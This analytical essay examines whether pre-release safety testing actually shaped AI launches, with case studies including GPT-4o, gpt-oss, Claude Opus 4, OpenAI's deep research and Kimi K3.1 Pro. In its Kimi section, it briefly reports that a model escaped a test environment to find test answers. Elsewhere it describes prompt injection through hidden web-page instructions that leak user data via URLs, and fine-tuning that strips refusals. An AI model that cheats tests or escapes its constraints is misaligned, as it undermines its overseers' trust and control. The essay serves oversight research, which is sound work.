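The hypothesis that a result decided the launch passes the hoop test on timing only if the result reached the decision-makers while the company could still realistically change its plan. When the dates are uncertain, the hypothesis fails only if the earliest date the result could have arrived is later than the latest date the company could have changed its plan. Suppose the result arrived between 9 and 11 May, and the plan became fixed between 10 and 13 May. The result could have arrived before the plan was fixed, so the hypothesis is not ruled out.

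There are three exceptions, in which testing influenced a launch even though the final result came too late.

- **Tests on an earlier version.** Since GPT-4, outside testers have worked on early versions of OpenAI's models before release, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Executives may have relied on those results and treated the last round as a check.
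- **Informal findings.** A tester may have warned an executive before anyone wrote a report.
- **Plans made in expectation of a result.** A company may prepare one launch for a clean result and another for an alarming one, or choose a date because it expects the model to pass.

Anyone who relies on an exception should be able to find some trace of it, such as a test report on the earlier version, a message or a written contingency plan. Otherwise, people could use the exceptions to save any hypothesis that fails the hoop test.

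### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to a Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. The tests took one week, and employees complained about the short testing period, the report said. It relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter and an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks.

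The representative agreed that the team had a week for testing and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was long enough to complete the tests. The team had prepared by doing dry runs and booking human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work.

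The representative also said that in April he and the company's leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. This fallback plan is more informative than the party. If his account is accurate, the final tests could have decided which version the public got, but OpenAI apparently meant to launch some version in May whatever the results.

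The table takes that last claim as the hypothesis.

| Trace | Standing | Test of the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders set the May date before testing | Reported by the Post from unnamed sources | Passes a hoop test |
| Party invitations went out before testing | Reported by the Post | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test |
| Testing took one week | Reported, and confirmed by OpenAI's representative | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test |
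| Leaders agreed to launch an earlier version if necessary | OpenAI's representative only | Passes a smoking-gun test, if accurate |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Alleged in court | None yet; if proved, strong evidence that the date came first |

The fallback plan is fairly credible evidence that the date was fixed. The representative was describing it to show that the company had been careful, so he had little reason to invent the part that suggests the date would not move. The party is weaker evidence, since OpenAI could have celebrated either version.

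By OpenAI's account, the final tests finished before the launch, so the rival hypothesis that they could have changed the release passes the hoop test on timing. Many employees expected the model to pass, so a clean result would not have surprised them. An outsider can't tell how much time the advisers and executives had to act on the results without knowing when they saw them.

### What the lawsuits add

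The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a suit over another user's death, repeats the claims about the single week and about Altman overruling safety staff.

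These are allegations, and some are not independent of the Post. The Raine complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports", and both complaints use the Post's quotation about the party. Both also say that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into that week, a detail the Post did not report. The claims about Google and the overruling also go beyond the Post's article. A launch plan from early 2024 that gave a later launch date would be good evidence for the claim about Google.

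The Raine complaint also says the rushed launch triggered the departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who resigned the next day. But the Post reported that Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's reinstatement the previous November, so the timing of his resignation is weak evidence that the launch caused it. The complaint cites William Saunders, a former research engineer who described a pattern of rushed safety work. He had resigned in February 2024, so his remark is evidence about the company's habits, not about tests run after he left.

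OpenAI responded in court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This doesn't contradict the Post's report, which was about tests for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons. An extra month of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

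The complaint's best evidence on that question is OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025. In it, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The second figure can't have influenced the 2024 launch if nobody had measured it by then. It is some evidence that a different test could have produced a worse result, but not of what Altman would have done with that result.

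### The open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, has a clearer public chronology.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 March | Altman announces the model for release within the year |
| June | First postponement |
| 11 July | Second postponement, days before the planned launch |
| 5 August | Release |

ActuIA gives the March date. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reports that in June Altman explained a delay by saying the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". In July he said OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. A company determined to keep to a date would be unlikely to say it didn't know how long the work would take. The June explanation also makes the July one a little more believable, because it shows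 that OpenAI didn't cite safety for every delay.

OpenAI did not list the tests it added in July. The main safety experiment it published simulated what an attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another on hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

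The models used for comparison help date some of this work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, finished its analysis before the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, that release came in the week of the second postponement. SecureBio had tested a maliciously trained version of gpt-oss, so the malicious-training experiment must have started before the delay. OpenAI's comparisons with Kimi K2 came later and were probably part of the extra work.

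When METR (2025) reviewed the methods, its recommendations had to be achievable in 14 business days. Counting from Monday 14 July, when the postponed launch week began, that period ends on 31 July, three working days before the release. The match is suggestive, but it may be a coincidence because METR doesn't say when its review started.

The test results gave no reason to stop. The biology version scored one point above o3, an existing OpenAI model, on one of the company's internal tests and below it on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the "High" threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

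The outside reviewers influenced the tests more than the model. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations by adding training data for the simulated attacker, replacing or updating tests, and clarifying its reports. METR had also suggested one low-priority protective measure, which it counts as not implemented. OpenAI then released the weights for anyone to download, as it had planned. There is no public sign that the results changed the model or who could get it.

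The decision to do more testing therefore probably caused the delay of about three weeks, but the results seem to have changed little. They may still have been decisive if a bad result would have stopped the release. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to our decision". This modest claim is plausible, since the results arrived while OpenAI could still have kept the weights private.

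METR asked what result would have counted as "High". OpenAI replied that it had written down thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. OpenAI also had METR remove, from its discussion of these criteria, a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. But an investigator would need a dated threshold and an early draft to check whether OpenAI had settled its standard before it saw the results.

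One rival explanation is that Kimi K2 led OpenAI to delay so that it could improve its own model first. The timing fits, but the published record shows additional safety work and no comparable effort to improve the product. Whatever caused the delay, waiting made the release easier to approve, and Kimi K2 may have been part of the reason. OpenAI gave weight to how much danger gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. The maliciously trained version had generally beaten the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. By August OpenAI could also compare it with two new Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and it concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

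### How long testers have

Testing time at OpenAI seems to have shrunk. Windows Central reported in 2025 that OpenAI's staff now had less time and fewer resources to find dangers, and that testers once had up to six months with GPT-4. But the article includes the launch party remark that the Post published in 2024, so it is only partly new evidence.

Other windows are hard to compare because they cover different things. The Frontier Model Forum's figure of a few days to a couple of weeks covers tests of particular dangerous skills. In 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, not before a public launch. OpenAI describes the outside review of gpt-oss as a "multi-week process", which included a one-hour question session with the researchers.

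A short testing window reduces the chance that testers find a problem, but it is weaker evidence about how executives would respond if testers found one. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability. At one company, a week of testing has a 30% chance of revealing the ability. If it did, executives would hold the model back 90% of the time. At another company, six weeks of testing has a 90% chance of revealing it, but executives would then hold the model back only 30% of the time. Each company would stop the launch 27% of the time. Six weeks of testing would raise the first company's figure to 81%. The second company already tests for that long, but its executives would usually launch the model even if testing revealed the ability.

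A short window can also have an innocent explanation. The new model may differ little from one that the company has already tested, or staff may have prepared the tests in advance, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o. A long window may only mean that the product wasn't ready.

The time between the end of testing and the last chance to change the launch plan is often more informative than the length of the tests. If testing ends two days before a launch and new safeguards take three weeks to build, the company can respond to an alarming result only by delaying, removing features or launching something else. An investigator should then ask whether it had prepared any of these options. OpenAI had prepared a fallback version of GPT-4o, which would have let it respond to a bad result without moving the date.

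## Traces in what changed before release

Changing a product takes more effort than issuing a safety statement. A misuse filter uses computing power on every request and sometimes blocks paying customers, so a company has less reason to add one just for appearances. An investigator can also compare the change with the test report, as in the earlier example of a filter that blocked exactly the attacks the testers had found.

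Outsiders can check some changes for themselves, for instance by sending the model requests that a new filter should block. They usually have to take the company's word for why it made the changes.

### Four questions about a change

The table lists four questions to ask about a change and shows how each answer bears on the hypothesis that a particular test result caused it.

| Question | Answer that favours the hypothesis | Opposite answer |
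| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the change fit the hazard found? | Yes: a smoking gun, if the fit is close and specific | No: fails a hoop test, unless the company had time only for a crude measure |
| Did the company plan it before the result? | No: passes a hoop test | Yes: fails the hoop test, unless the company could still have dropped the plan |
| Did it cost the developer something? | Yes: a straw in the wind | No: a straw in the other direction |
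| Did the developer reverse it when a retest passed? | Yes: a smoking gun, if nothing else changed at the time | No: weakens the hypothesis only slightly |

A broad change is weak evidence that an evaluation prompted it, because it could be a response to almost any hazard. An expensive restriction is mainly evidence against the explanation that the company wanted publicity, since a server shortage can also lead to expensive restrictions.

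The question about reversal works better for delays and limits on access than for filters. If a model passes a retest because its new filter works, the company should widen access but keep the filter. It has reason to remove the filter only if new tests show that the model is safe without it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

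The biological evaluations used stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks than the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some outside testers also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

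Anthropic said that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and that judging a model takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold. An uncertain result was enough to require the stronger protections, because its framework required them for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains.

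The company had also planned the protections before it had that result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to launch under ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on the biological tasks. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to have time to improve them.

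The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers had published the method in January 2025. Before launching Opus 4, the company ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers on 3.7 Sonnet.

The classifiers fit the hazard well. They covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. But Anthropic had developed the classifiers before it tested Opus 4, so those tests can't explain the fit. The classifiers also needed what Anthropic called moderate extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and the company added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. These drawbacks make it unlikely that Anthropic adopted the protections for publicity, but they would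 have been the same if it had acted only on its earlier plan.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time as Opus 4, seems to offer a useful comparison. Its improvements were more modest and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic says that, based on its assessments, it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3. However, the earlier plan covered only the most advanced model, so it would have led to the same difference in protections.

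Opus 4's results were therefore probably not decisive for the choice of ASL-3 over ASL-2. The results for 3.7 Sonnet are more likely to have been decisive, although Anthropic also cited the general pace of progress, which might have been enough on its own. The Opus 4 evaluations may still have been decisive for the release, because Anthropic had to rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections before launch, and a much worse result would presumably have delayed or changed the release.

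Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing cleared Opus 4. Removing them after that result would have shown that the company's choices depended on its tests. Anthropic was still using protections of this kind on Opus 5 in 2026, but Opus 5 is a stronger model, so this doesn't show what the company would have done if tests had cleared Opus 4.

### OpenAI's deep research

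In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web in many steps and writes a report. It did not offer the model through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. In the original system card, OpenAI linked this decision to persuasion risk, writing that it was "only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API" while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* preserves that sentence.

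OpenAI soon withdrew this explanation. It said the card was incorrectly worded and that its persuasion work was separate from the API decision, according to a TechCrunch update reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The corrected card leaves the sentence out.

The restriction did fit the hazard. Anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would want to automate thousands of requests, which is much easier through an API. But the test results in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave little reason to single out this model:

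- **Arguing with people.** Human graders compared its arguments with replies that had changed people's minds on Reddit. Like OpenAI's other models, it scored around the 80th to 90th percentile of the human replies.
- **Getting money.** Playing a con artist, it persuaded another AI model to pay in 36% of conversations.
- **Planting a word.** It got another model to say a secret word without realising it in 24% of games, against 62% for o3-mini, which OpenAI already offered through the API.

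OpenAI rated the persuasion risk "Medium", a level at which its framework allowed deployment. It also said deep research was too slow and used too much computing power for a mass campaign. The same facts suggest a rival explanation, that OpenAI lacked the capacity to serve the model to developers. That month it was also short of chips for GPT-4.5.

The correction is fairly credible because OpenAI gave up credit for caution by making it. But it had another possible motive, since the original sentence implied that a "Medium" rating might not be safe enough for the API.

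OpenAI later opened the API to versions of o3 and o4-mini built for deep research, as The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports. It does not seem to have published a persuasion retest first, but in April 2025 it had dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. If persuasion had been the obstacle, changing the policy may have removed it. But a capacity shortage or an unfinished product for developers would explain the sequence at least as well. The persuasion evaluation probably did not keep deep research out of the API.

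Other changes to deep research are more closely matched to the hazards they address. A web page can contain hidden instructions that trick the model into sending a user's private data to an attacker, for example by putting the data in a web address. OpenAI trained the model to resist these instructions and stopped it from constructing or visiting arbitrary addresses. In one set of tests with images, the most successful attack worked 18.5% of the time before the safeguards and 2.6% after.

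### Scores before and after safeguards

Someone who sees only the 2.6% can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was hard to trick in the first place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both scores. A score before safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after getting around them, and a score afterwards estimates what the protected model would do. They distinguish four cases:

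| | The protected model refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before the next model |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe behind a restricted API, but not as open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

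*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses chemistry questions to show that two models with similar knowledge can have very different safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with chemical weapons, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time.

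Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2025 and found that few reported scores from both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI had reported both for o1, while Anthropic had published only scores from before safeguards and Google only scores from after.

The deep research card gives scores from before and after safeguards for some biological tests. On long questions about creating a biological threat, OpenAI reports that the model scored above 20% in every category before safeguards and 0% afterwards, because it refused to answer. On multiple-choice questions about fixing virology experiments, its score fell only from 62% to 55%. The safeguards blocked explicit requests for help with a threat but left most of the practical laboratory knowledge available. For persuasion, OpenAI published only the finished model's scores, explaining that the model did not refuse those tasks.

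A fall in the score shows that a safeguard changed the model, but not that a test result led the company to add it, because many companies routinely add refusals to every model. The two versions may also differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI's unprotected version of deep research went through a different final stage of training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to release the weights by 4 November. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later training that develops particular skills.

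Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

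Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of its choice. These are the scores that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
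| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very capable at hacking. The released K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3, and without the removal the rise would have been 57 points. Someone who saw only the scores for K3 and the released model might conclude that Moonshot had done nothing about hacking.

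The change fits Moonshot's stated aim better than a general wish to make the model harmless. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The removal took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. It seems to have weakened the model only modestly in other areas, since the released version still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

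Moonshot had to choose the training data before it could test the finished model, so the 81% score can't have prompted the removal. An earlier result or any of several other events might have prompted it.

| Possible prompt | Date in 2026 | Fit with the removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British and American government tests of Kimi K3 | 23 July | Good on subject, but the result was mild |
| K3's escape from a test environment | Early August | Poor |
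| Z.ai's delay of a rival open model | 14 August | Good |
| Moonshot's own tests during training | Not published | Very good |
| China's draft export controls | Mid-October | Good on subject, but probably too late |

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But K3 was far behind the best American models and never achieved full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks. Moonshot released K3's weights anyway, so this result alone probably didn't alarm the company much.

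The escape was a public embarrassment, but Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that K3 was looking for the answers to a test and did not try to hack anything once it was out. Since the problem was cheating, removing hacking material would be an odd way to fix it.

Pressure from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is a stronger rival explanation. Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot may have felt it had to show similar caution. This could explain why Moonshot acted, but not why it removed material from those two parts of the training.

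The draft export controls would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. They appeared about a week before the announcement, which left little time to retrain a model of nearly three trillion parameters, though officials might have warned the company earlier.

Moonshot's own tests during training therefore most likely prompted the change. They explain both its timing and its form, because the company removed the two data sources it had traced the rising scores to. But this account comes from Moonshot and gives no dates. If Moonshot trained the unfiltered version first, the 90.5% score may have led it to remove the data and train again. If it built that version later for comparison, only earlier scores could have influenced the choice. Dated training logs would show which version it trained first.

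## Written records, testimony and silence

Companies rarely publish dated training logs like the ones that would show how Moonshot came to filter Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders mostly rely on documents written for a particular reader and on what people remember later. Historians ask who wrote such a source, when and for whom. For a launch, another useful question is whether the author would have written the same thing if the evaluation had made no difference. If so, even an official document has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is little help in judging whether the evaluation mattered.

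The table ranks common records, roughly, by how much they can reveal about whether a result was decisive.

| Record | Author, time and reader | Would they have written it anyway? | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping rule | Executives or safety staff, before the result, for colleagues or a regulator | Less likely if the rule is specific | Evidence of what a different result would have led to |
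| Decision memo or minutes | People at the meeting, within days, for colleagues | Sometimes, to look responsible | The reasons and the options they rejected |
| Staff messages | Employees, within hours, for each other | Seldom, if they complain about a result's effects | A smoking gun |
| Sworn testimony | Participants, often years later, for a court | Perhaps, but lying is a crime | Conversations that nobody wrote down |
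| Sign-off record | Managers, just before launch, for the file | Almost always | A hoop test of who had the result, and when |
| Former employees' accounts | People who have left, for the press | Perhaps, out of anger or loyalty | Leads to documents and witnesses |
| System card | The company, after the decision, for the public | Almost always | Test results and methods |
| Executive's statement | The executive, after the decision, for customers and investors | Almost always | A straw in the wind |

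The table omits leaks and court exhibits because they are ways for a record to become public rather than kinds of record. A leaked memo is as good as any other once it is confirmed as genuine, but the leaker chose which memo to release. Lawyers also choose exhibits that help their side. A message that reads "we're shipping it anyway" may look different when read with the twenty messages before it, so an investigator should try to get the whole thread.

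A signature proves that a manager had the test report, but not that the manager read it. A sign-off record is more useful when it sets conditions for the launch. If a manager approved a launch "subject to the new filter passing its retest", and staff launched the model the day after the filter passed, the record connects the launch date to the test result.

Lawyers often review board minutes, and a company that expects lawsuits may record only that the board discussed safety. Drafts and slides from the same meeting are often better evidence, because they may include a later launch date that the executives considered and rejected.

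### Rules written before the result

Most records of a launch cover what happened, but a stopping rule is one of the few that directly cover what would have happened if the evaluation results had been different.

Suppose a company writes, before testing, that it won't launch a model that completes three of ten simulated network attacks until a new filter stops them. The model completes one, and the company launches it. A company that never meant to stop would have launched too. But this company wrote its rule before anyone knew the score, so it could not have set the threshold just above that score. The rule also exposes the executives to some risk, because ignoring it would leave proof.

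In the earlier example of a clean result followed by an unrestricted launch, the chance that the result was decisive was five in nine. Suppose 40% of companies that would really stop a launch after a bad result write a specific rule like this one, compared with 10% of companies that would launch regardless. Finding the rule then multiplies the odds by four, from 5:4 to 20:4, and raises the chance to five in six.

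A rule is much less useful if no current model could reach the threshold, or if the company has moved its thresholds after earlier results. The rule also has to specify how to score the test. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A threshold of 0.5 would have allowed the launch under the first method but not the second. Scores also depend on the testers' effort. On one set of hacking tests, other researchers raised the score of Meta's model from 5% to 100% by using the same model more effectively.

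The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds a core component of safety frameworks. Most of these thresholds describe an ability rather than a score, so someone at the company has to decide which test scores demonstrate that ability, and can do so after seeing the results.

### Which results would have changed the conclusion

In spring 2025 the leading developers published many test results, but mostly did not explain which results would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered that test nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain why these scores left o3 below the danger threshold, or what score would have put it above.

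Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company said that one biology test was no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it again reported scores below the threshold on that test without mentioning the earlier judgement.

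An outsider can't tell from reports like these whether any result would have stopped the launch. This doesn't show that none would have, because a company may keep its stopping rules private, as OpenAI told METR it had done with its biology thresholds for gpt-oss.

The reports of 2026 are longer, and outside reviewers have seen more of the evidence behind them, but the problem remains. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen non-public material. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of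 losing control of AI were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the investigators.

One exception is Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed it with access to redacted text and found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though a report can describe its tests accurately and still fail to justify its conclusion.

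Reviewers and developers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. When there is such a disagreement, even a rule written in advance leaves some doubt about what the company should have done.

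### Evidence that the public did not see

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a public and a private version, so comparing them can show how the intended reader affects a document. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

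In October, three reviewers from METR assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

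Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This review shows that a public report can leave out important evidence, including evidence unfavourable to the company, though it doesn't show why Anthropic launched any particular model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it and made no redactions, which is somewhat to its credit. But when companies hold a veto, a lack of critical reviews is hard to interpret, because outsiders might never hear about one that a company blocked.

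Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. For this reason, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

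METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave readers more information about its redactions. It stated that, except where METR noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the missing material matters.

### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2022 to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared he confirmed that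 they had included an early version of GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

Microsoft's second statement is more credible than its first because it embarrassed the company and supported its critic. If it is accurate, the board's review could not have decided whether those users in India got the model, and the later approval looks like ratification of a release that had already happened.

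Another episode shows the value of asking for the sign-off record. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, excerpted in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

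Hagey also described a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Altman had reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a safety board review unnecessary. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying this. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the lawyers.

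Murati testified under oath, which makes this better evidence than an interview. But she was recalling a conversation from more than two years earlier, and she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. Altman might also have misunderstood the lawyer, in which case his statement was false but not a lie. The book and the testimony are probably not independent, because the documents Hagey described included screenshots from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had sent those documents to the directors. The original messages would be stronger evidence than either later account because they predate the lawsuit.

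A jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's change from its original structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the safety review is right. Even if Murati's account is accurate, it doesn't show what a review would have found, or whether a bad finding would have stopped the launch.

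### Who can read the records

Some of the records that would answer these questions now exist because of laws and official demands, but the public can read only a few of them.

| Source | Records | Who can read them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and reports on new models with summaries of risk assessments | Anyone, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | State officials |
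| EU code of practice | Safety frameworks and detailed reports on each model | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | Existing company documents, and testimony from executives | The commission's staff, unless a case makes them public |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it launches. The developer can redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years, so the full version may still exist if a court asks for it. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, though their reports are exempt from public records requests.

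The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign it must provide something closer to a stopping rule. They have to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions the risks would no longer be acceptable, and how they decided to go ahead. An investigator using process tracing would ask almost exactly these questions. But developers may write their answers after seeing the test results, so the answers are weaker evidence than a rule written before the tests.

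The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents that a company never meant to show outsiders. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Within the scope of such a demand, the company no longer chooses which documents an outsider sees. But the commission is investigating possible harm to consumers, so its staff may never ask why a launch date moved.

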